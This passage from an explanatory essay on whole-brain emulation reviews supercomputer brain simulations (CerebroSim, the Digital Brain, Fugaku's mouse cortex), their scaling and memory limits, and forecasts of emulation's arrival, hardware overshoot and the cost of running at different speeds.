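Feng and colleagues measured weak scaling by enlarging the model along with the machine, from 144 nodes to 18,432. With 128 times as many nodes, the machine did about 116 times as much work per second, an efficiency of 91%. Including the time to set up and shut down the simulation lowers this to 77%.

They also tested strong scaling with models of three sizes:

| Model | Nodes | Efficiency |
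|---|---|---|
| Quarter of a brain | 576 to 9,216 | 90% |
| Half a brain | 2,304 to 9,216 | 93% |
| Half a brain | 2,304 to 18,432 | 71% |
| Whole brain | 4,608 to 18,432 | 94% |

With four times as many nodes, the whole-brain simulation ran about 3.8 times as fast, an efficiency of 94%. For half a brain, doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 made the simulation only about 1.5 times as fast, because each node had too little calculation left to keep it busy while it communicated.

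But efficiency doesn't depend only on the amount of work per node. A quarter of a brain on 9,216 nodes gives each node as many neurons as half a brain on 18,432, yet the smaller simulation kept an efficiency of 90%. The comparison is imperfect because each percentage is relative to a different starting point, but it suggests that communication gets harder to hide as the network and the machine grow together.

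A whole-brain simulation would need 36,864 nodes to have as few neurons per node as the half-brain test, but LineShine has only 22,680. The 94% therefore shows that a whole-brain simulation can use this machine efficiently, but not that a machine twice as large would run it twice as fast.

These tests also don't show how close CerebroSim comes to real time or how its speed compares with the Digital Brain's. In the weak-scaling test, calculation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, but Feng and colleagues don't say how much brain time the program simulated.

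### Regenerated and stored synapses

Like Izhikevich's program, CerebroSim can regenerate synapses instead of storing them, which saves much more memory. When a neuron fires, CerebroSim combines the neuron's identity number with a few other fixed values to make a seed for a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers, so the program recreates the same targets, strengths and delays each time the neuron fires. It uses them to deliver the spike and then discards them.

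In the test on 144 nodes, this cut memory use to 21.8% of the original, or about a third of what the smaller index needed with stored synapses. Feng and colleagues report that it hardly affected the running time, because LineShine's cores generate random numbers very quickly.

Feng and colleagues don't say whether the full-scale run regenerated its 100 trillion synapses, but it probably stored them. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes because of its memory use. Those nodes have about 2,650 terabytes, or 27 bytes per synapse. Half as many nodes would have 13 bytes per synapse, and if that wasn't enough, the program was almost certainly storing something for each synapse. LineShine has plenty of room for stored synapses, since all 18,432 nodes have over 10,000 terabytes, compared with the earlier estimate of 700 terabytes for the synapses alone.

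A run with regenerated synapses would be of little help in estimating how much memory an emulation needs, because an emulation has to store the synapses found in the scan, including whatever the person has learned.

A hybrid program could handle some kinds of learning by regenerating each neuron's random targets and storing only the synapse strengths that experience has changed. If every synapse eventually changed, storing a 2-byte strength for each would take 200 terabytes. The method could help researchers study learning in a made-up brain, but an emulation would also have to store the targets, because those come from the scan.

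Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the Digital Brain doesn't store information about individual synapses. But *Digital Twin Brain*, by the team that wrote the program, describes tables that list, for every connection, the GPU and neuron it comes from, its type and its strength. The team is the better authority on its own program, so the program's memory use is probably a fair guide to how much memory storing the connections takes.

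### Building a network across thousands of GPUs

Before a simulation can start, the machine has to create the connections and work out where each neuron must send its spikes. Golosio and colleagues had each GPU do its share of this work without exchanging messages with the others. When a neuron on one GPU has targets on another, the second GPU keeps an "image" of the neuron, which does no calculation but holds the list of local targets. When the neuron fires, its GPU sends the position of the image, and the receiving GPU delivers the spike as if a local neuron had fired.

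The team tested this on the macaque model with 32 GPUs. Building the network took 55.5 seconds, compared with 686 when the main processors built it. The simulation's speed hardly changed, with a real-time factor of about 15. The number of visual areas on each GPU depended on its memory, not on the brain's structure. Each of the 32 GPUs held one area because it had no room for more, while eight newer GPUs with 64 gigabytes of memory each were enough for all 32 areas.

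They then built a simpler random network on up to 1,024 GPUs. With 225,000 neurons and 2.5 billion synapses per GPU, the largest run had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. For larger networks, they used only four GPUs, each building the share it would hold in a machine with thousands of GPUs. They could measure how much memory and preparation time each GPU would need this way, but not how fast the simulation would run, because the missing parts exchange no spikes.

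Based on these results, Golosio and colleagues expect that JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Jülich, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. That is about a quarter as many neurons as a human brain has, but the full number of synapses, which is roughly the makeup of the cortex alone.

The GPUs can prepare independently here because each generates its connections from simple rules. An emulation would have to load scanned wiring from storage and sort hundreds of terabytes of it so that every synapse reached the right processor. But it would do this only once per run, and the image neurons would work just as well with scanned connections.

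### A mouse cortex in more detail

All these human-scale models use very simple neurons. A 2025 simulation on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku had fewer neurons but modeled them in much greater biological detail. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* describes it as a copy of the whole mouse cortex, with 86 interconnected regions. It had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses.

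The mouse cortex simulation took up most of Fugaku, one of the largest computers in the world. According to Feng and colleagues, it used 145,728 nodes, so each had only about 62 neurons, compared with 4.7 million in CerebroSim. Nodes on the two machines aren't equivalent, and the Fugaku team may have used more than the model needed in order to run it faster. Even so, the gap gives some idea of how much more hardware a detailed simulation needs.

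The extra detail does make it easier to keep many processors busy. The Fugaku program kept speeding up past 150,000 nodes because detailed neurons need a lot of calculation between exchanges of spikes.

### Why these are not emulations

An emulation has to follow a map of one particular brain's synapses, which MRI can't provide. A cortical voxel in the Digital Brain contains about 830,000 neurons. The scan estimates how strongly two voxels connect, and the program chooses at random which neurons to connect. Only 0.72% of possible voxel pairs have any connection, so about 4 million measured values describe some 24 trillion connections, or about 6 million connections per value. Diffusion MRI also can't show which direction a fibre carries signals.

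Other parts of the wiring don't come from the scanned person. The Digital Brain's cortical circuit is based on measurements from cats, and CerebroSim draws its synaptic strengths and delays from normal distributions. Two people with similar scans would get nearly the same model, even if they had learned different things.

Neither model can learn, because its synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity, saying there is too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. Lu and colleagues list it among the features a better model should include.

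The strongest evidence that any of these models behaves like a brain comes from the Digital Brain. At rest, its simulated blood-flow signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with those in Feng's MRI scans. This is less impressive than it sounds because the team had continually adjusted the model's parameters to match the same signals. They fitted a smaller version with 200 million neurons, then drew the large model's parameters from the resulting distributions.

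The team also simulated a task in which Feng looked at 30 pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant each one was. They worked out what input would reproduce the activity recorded in Feng's visual cortex, fed that input, rather than the pictures, into the simulated visual cortex, and let the activity spread. Across the whole brain, the simulated signals had an average correlation of about 0.5 with the real ones, but this includes the visual region the team had fitted, where the correlation was 0.98.

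They then trained a statistical model to predict Feng's ratings from his real brain activity and applied it to the simulated activity. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings, so the simulated activity contained some information about his reactions. The simulation did not produce ratings itself. Its input was recorded activity from Feng's visual cortex rather than pictures, and much of the information could have come from that recording.

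CerebroSim has had even less testing of this kind. Feng and colleagues show the spikes of 5,638 neurons under "normal" and "epileptic" settings and describe the epileptic pattern as more irregular and clustered. They don't compare either pattern with recordings from people, and the simulation didn't perform a task.

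## Forecasts: what the architecture implies for dates, cost and speed

Machines can already simulate as many simple neurons as a human brain has, but forecasts of the first human emulation range from the middle of this century to well into the next. With simple neuron models, memory and communication usually limit a simulation before arithmetic does, so operations per second, which forecasters often use as their only measure of hardware, is a poor guide to when machines will be adequate.

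### Sandberg's model of 2014

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 imaginary futures by drawing random values for the things nobody knows. In each one, emulation arrives once three things exist: a computer that a project can afford, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The arrival date is the latest of the three:

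T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The hardware date is the year when a given budget buys enough operations a second to run the emulation. To calculate it, the program picks a level of detail at random, usually electrophysiology or a neighbouring level, and looks up how many operations a second that level requires. It then picks a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, and a curve for the future price of computing. Sandberg fitted each curve to a different random sample of historical data. The curves are S-shaped because physical limits must eventually slow progress.

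Research on scanning and neuroscience starts at the same time, within 30 years. Scanning then takes about ten years, give or take ten. The time for neuroscience varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because it is hard to know in advance what kind of problem interpreting a scan will be.

Suppose one of these futures requires a simulation of electrophysiology, at 10²² operations a second, and has a budget of $100 million. The project then needs 10¹⁴ operations a second per dollar. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of a leading supercomputer at $600 million, so El Capitan provides about 3 × 10⁹ per dollar, roughly 35,000 times too little. If that figure doubled every two years from 2024, the hardware would be ready in about 2054. If scanning were ready in 2040 and neuroscience in 2060, emulation would arrive in 2060, the latest of the three dates. A budget of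 $1 million would delay the hardware to about 2067. With the original budget, modelling metabolites as well would take a thousand times as many operations and delay the hardware to about 2074.

Across the futures in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053, a quarter after 2080, and 2.4% before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all the futures, computers never became powerful enough.

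*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still quotes a 50% probability of emulation by 2064, but credits it to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap and omits the condition that emulation is eventually achieved. If we include the possibility that it never is, the 50% date moves to the early 2070s.

The result also depends heavily on the price curve. When Sandberg used a different set of historical prices, the median moved to 2059, but 51% of the futures never reached emulation. When he replaced the S-shaped curves with steady exponential growth, the median moved to 2115, because the long-run trend is slower than the growth since 2000. He advises readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because they mostly combine his own guesses.

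### Counting operations but not memory or messages

Sandberg's model leaves out memory because he assumed that computers would very likely have enough storage for any level of detail many years before they had enough processing power. By the 2008 estimates, El Capitan has about half the memory required for electrophysiology but only 1/5,700 of the speed, so he was right about that level of detail. He was wrong about spiking neurons, for which the machine is already fast enough but has only two thirds of the memory.

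The model has no term for communication either, so its forecast is the same whether the processors are in one building or on different continents. Real simulations run far below a machine's peak speed, and CerebroSim reached only about 1% of LineShine's. If a forecaster assumed peak speed and an emulation also reached only 1%, the forecast would be about 13 years too early at one doubling every two years. Going a single step from electrophysiology to metabolites changes the forecast more, delaying it by 20 years.

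The model also simplifies in the opposite direction, by assuming that the emulation must run in real time. A project that accepted a thousandth of that speed would need the same amount of memory but only a thousandth of the processing power, which would bring the hardware date forward by about 20 years.

### Hardware arrived, but emulation did not

One hardware forecast has come true. In 2019, *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* predicted that supercomputers of the 2020s would be able to run realistic spiking simulations of the whole human brain. Its own simulation, on the K computer, covered more than a third of the human cortex. It estimated that a full cortex and cerebellum would need a little over four times the resources, and that the next machines would be about a hundred times faster. The Digital Brain and CerebroSim have since reached the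 size of the whole human brain, though with random connections between individual neurons.

Wang and Aimone (2024) ask in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* whether the brain's size or its complexity will be the bigger challenge from now on. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will be complexity. They name memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammalian brains, but consider the lack of data a more fundamental limit. Researchers very rarely have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that physical and ethical constraints will ever allow anyone to record activity cell by cell across a human brain.

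A map of the human brain's wiring is also a long way off. At current speeds, scanning one human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Correcting the errors in a map of a mouse brain could cost more than $1 billion. GeekWire's report on the Fugaku simulation of mouse cortex quotes the view that making such simulations biologically realistic would take much more experimental data and model building.

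Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists, whose median dates for emulation were 2045 for a nematode worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The neuroscientists saw a 10% chance of human emulation by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. A simulation of the worm's 302 neurons fits easily on one GPU, so hardware can't explain the expected wait until 2045. Hardware could partly explain the gap between mouse and human, but the researchers didn't ask for reasons.

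The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) also don't expect emulation soon, and they list both scanning and computing among the constraints. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls for a concerted effort to industrialise neuroscience, which a faster computer would do little to replace.

### Whether spare hardware will be waiting

If scans and models arrive last, computers will have kept improving, and the first successful project could run many copies of its emulation immediately. Sandberg calls this "overshoot" and measures it by how many emulations $1 million can run when the first one arrives. He chose $1 million because an emulation costing that much would be roughly competitive with a human worker.

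When hardware is the last requirement to be met, the overshoot is between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford its computer. When scanning or neuroscience is last, the overshoot is most often below 1,000, but in a quarter of cases it reaches several billion. The most extreme cases occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes very late, and Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take them.

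The order in which hardware, neuroscience and scanning become good enough also affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers will emulate smaller animals first, and everyone will be able to see that a human brain needs a bigger machine. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after years of little progress. If scanning comes last, a few scanned people might become the templates for very many emulations.

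If Zanichelli and colleagues are right that data is the main barrier, spare hardware is more likely, but limited memory could keep the amount small. Between the Earth Simulator of 2004 and El Capitan, processing speed grew about 42,400-fold and memory only 540-fold. At those rates, a forecast that counts only operations would predict about 80 times as much spare capacity after 20 years as one that counts only memory. Energy could also be a limit. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, an emulation uses far more power than a living brain, and in some it uses more than the world's current electricity production.

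Even if a scan and a good model appeared tomorrow, there would be no spare hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that a fairly detailed human emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, a type of GPU common in AI clusters. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost $600 million. This corresponds to an overshoot of about 0.0017, near the bottom of Sandberg's range for hardware-limited cases.

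### More copies or a faster emulation

Sandberg points out that an emulation's speed depends on how well a brain can be divided among processors. The first emulation might already use so many processors that adding more would not speed it up. Its owners could then use spare hardware to run more copies, but if they preferred one very fast emulation, they would need faster cores and links.

The usual reply is that computers have been growing more parallel for years and still have far fewer processors than a brain has neurons. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each GPU would simulate 860,000 neurons, so the work could be split among many more processors. Purpose-built machines divide the work further. One of them, Intel's Hala Point system at Sandia National Laboratories, can simulate 1.15 billion neurons.

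Even though few neurons fire at any moment, there is still a lot of work to share among the 100,000 GPUs. At one spike per neuron per second, 8.6 million neurons fire in every 0.1 ms and cause 10 billion synaptic events, or 100,000 per GPU. Speed is limited by the time needed to exchange spikes, not by a shortage of work.

### Clusters built for AI

AI companies own some of the world's largest collections of fast processors, such as xAI's Colossus. Zanichelli and colleagues quote 10²⁰ operations a second for that cluster, but that speed relies on circuits for multiplying dense blocks of numbers. Spikes arrive at scattered synapses, so a simulator can't make much use of these circuits. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the usable speed of an H100 at 67 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would perform 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, a fifteenth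 of the quoted figure but still about 20 times what the five-compartment model needs.

The networks are a worse match. During training, GPUs mostly exchange large blocks of data in regular patterns that engineers can plan. Feng and colleagues explain that standard communication software scales best with this kind of traffic, in which all the processes join in one structured operation. To simulate spikes, each process must send tiny messages to thousands of destinations, with different deadlines. Some brain regions also fire more and have more connections than others, so traffic piles up at a few processes.

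LineShine is a supercomputer without GPUs, but these problems come from the spikes, so an AI cluster would probably have them too. Feng and colleagues' relay method may also work there, since it ran only 19% to 35% slower on a standard message library than on their custom layer.

The volume of data looks manageable at human speed. In the worked example with 22,000 processors, each processor received nearly 300 gigabits of spike data a second when neurons were placed at random. GPUs in AI clusters commonly have a network link of 400 gigabits a second each, which leaves little room to run the emulation faster. Placing connected neurons in the same server would help, because GPUs within a server have much faster links to one another.

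Brain simulations on AI hardware have had mixed results. Four Graphcore chips ran one cortical circuit 22.7 times faster than real time, while the Digital Brain, using 14,012 GPUs, ran at best 65 times slower than real time. Software is part of the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues note that engineers have spent a decade learning to spread AI training over large clusters, while most neuroscientists still work with one GPU or a few.

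### What speed costs

The economist Robin Hanson worked out how the cost of an emulation depends on its speed while writing *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulated people. According to *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015), he reasoned that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice as much processing but the same amount of memory. Slowing an emulation down therefore saves money while processing is the main cost, but saves almost nothing once memory is. The slowest emulations should run at about the speed where the two costs are equal.

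For example, take an emulation that needs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second to run in real time and 2.6 petabytes of memory, near the top of the range for the five-compartment model. Suppose that processing costs $300 per trillion operations a second and memory costs $10 per gigabyte. If s is the speed relative to a human,

cost = $26 million + s × $90 million

The hardware costs $116 million at human speed, $35 million at a tenth of human speed, and almost $27 million at a hundredth. The fixed cost equals the cost that scales with speed at s = 0.29, where s is speed as a fraction of human speed, so there is little reason to run much slower than a third of human speed.

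Hanson's own estimate was far lower. He thought the slowest emulations would run at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth.

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about storage and detail. A very slow emulation could be stored on disks instead of in fast memory. At $20 per terabyte, the disks would cost only $52,000, and storage and processing would cost the same at about 1/1,700 of human speed. With the 2008 estimates for electrophysiology and the original prices, that speed would be about 1/30,000 of human speed. Hanson assumed that processing and memory would keep getting cheaper at similar rates. If memory prices fall more slowly than processing prices, the slowest worthwhile speed will rise.

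At high speeds, communication breaks the proportionality. Suppose that $90 million buys enough processors to compute a 0.1 ms step in 100 microseconds, and that they then spend 3.2 microseconds exchanging spikes, the minimum for three hops on LineShine. To run ten times faster than a human, the machine has to finish each step in 10 microseconds. Only 6.8 remain for computing, so it needs 14.7 times the processors instead of ten:

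| Speed relative to a human | Processing cost in proportion to speed | Processing cost with exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | $93 million |
| 10 | $900 million | $1.3 billion |
| 20 | $1.8 billion | $5 billion |
| 30 | $2.7 billion | $67.5 billion |

One emulation running at five times human speed costs slightly less than five running at human speed, because it needs only one set of memory. At ten times human speed, the single emulation costs more than ten at human speed. An emulation cannot run faster than about 31 times human speed at any price.

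The table is optimistic, because exchanges usually take longer as more processors are added. With a minimum delay of 1 ms, the limit would rise to about 310. Hanson's typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human, which would also require exchanges that take less than a microsecond.

### Whether emulation could matter for the arrival of advanced AI

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence, and whether it would make a difference if it did. The paper forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive first, because scanning a brain and learning how its neurons change over time are the slow steps. Hardware hardly affects this forecast, but it matters much more to whether emulation would make a difference.

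The estimate starts from Zanichelli and colleagues' five-compartment model and adds long-term plasticity. With event-driven synapses and compact number formats, the emulation needs about 3.5 petabytes, enough to fill roughly 40,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The central figure of 20,000 H100s assumes that the program can also delete many of the weakest synapses, a method researchers haven't validated for detailed brain models. Deleting synapses would be risky in an emulation meant to keep a particular person's memories.

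At $2 per GPU-hour, 20,000 GPUs cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation needs them all for their memory, so running it more slowly would not lower the hourly cost, as Hanson's reasoning implies. The same GPUs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The assessment uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One percent of that capacity could run 50 emulations.

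The assessment also estimates that an emulation could run at most about five times faster than a human. Each GPU would hold 4.3 million neurons and take 11 microseconds to compute a 0.1 ms step. Ten times human speed would allow only 10 microseconds per step, so it would be out of reach even if communication took no time.

Even fivefold looks optimistic, because the 11 microseconds cover only arithmetic. If each compartment has four two-byte variables, the data for the neurons on one GPU takes up 172 megabytes, more than its cache can hold. Reading and rewriting that data at 3 terabytes a second takes about 115 microseconds, which is slower than real time. Running ten steps each time a neuron's data is loaded would cut this to about 12 microseconds per step, but only if the minimum delay between neurons were at least 1 ms.

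These numbers are rough. The assessment describes its appendices, which contain the detailed hardware estimates, as mostly the work of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and less polished than the main text. Memory per chip is rising, and about 12,000 GPUs with 288 gigabytes each could hold the full 3.5 petabytes. A much simpler model might do the same cognitive work with far less hardware, but according to the assessment it probably wouldn't stay faithful to the person over months or years.

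An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour to run and thinks at five times human speed costs $8,000 for each hour of its thinking. The assessment compares this with about $200 an hour for a senior human worker. If the GPUs became ten times cheaper, an hour of thinking would still cost $800.
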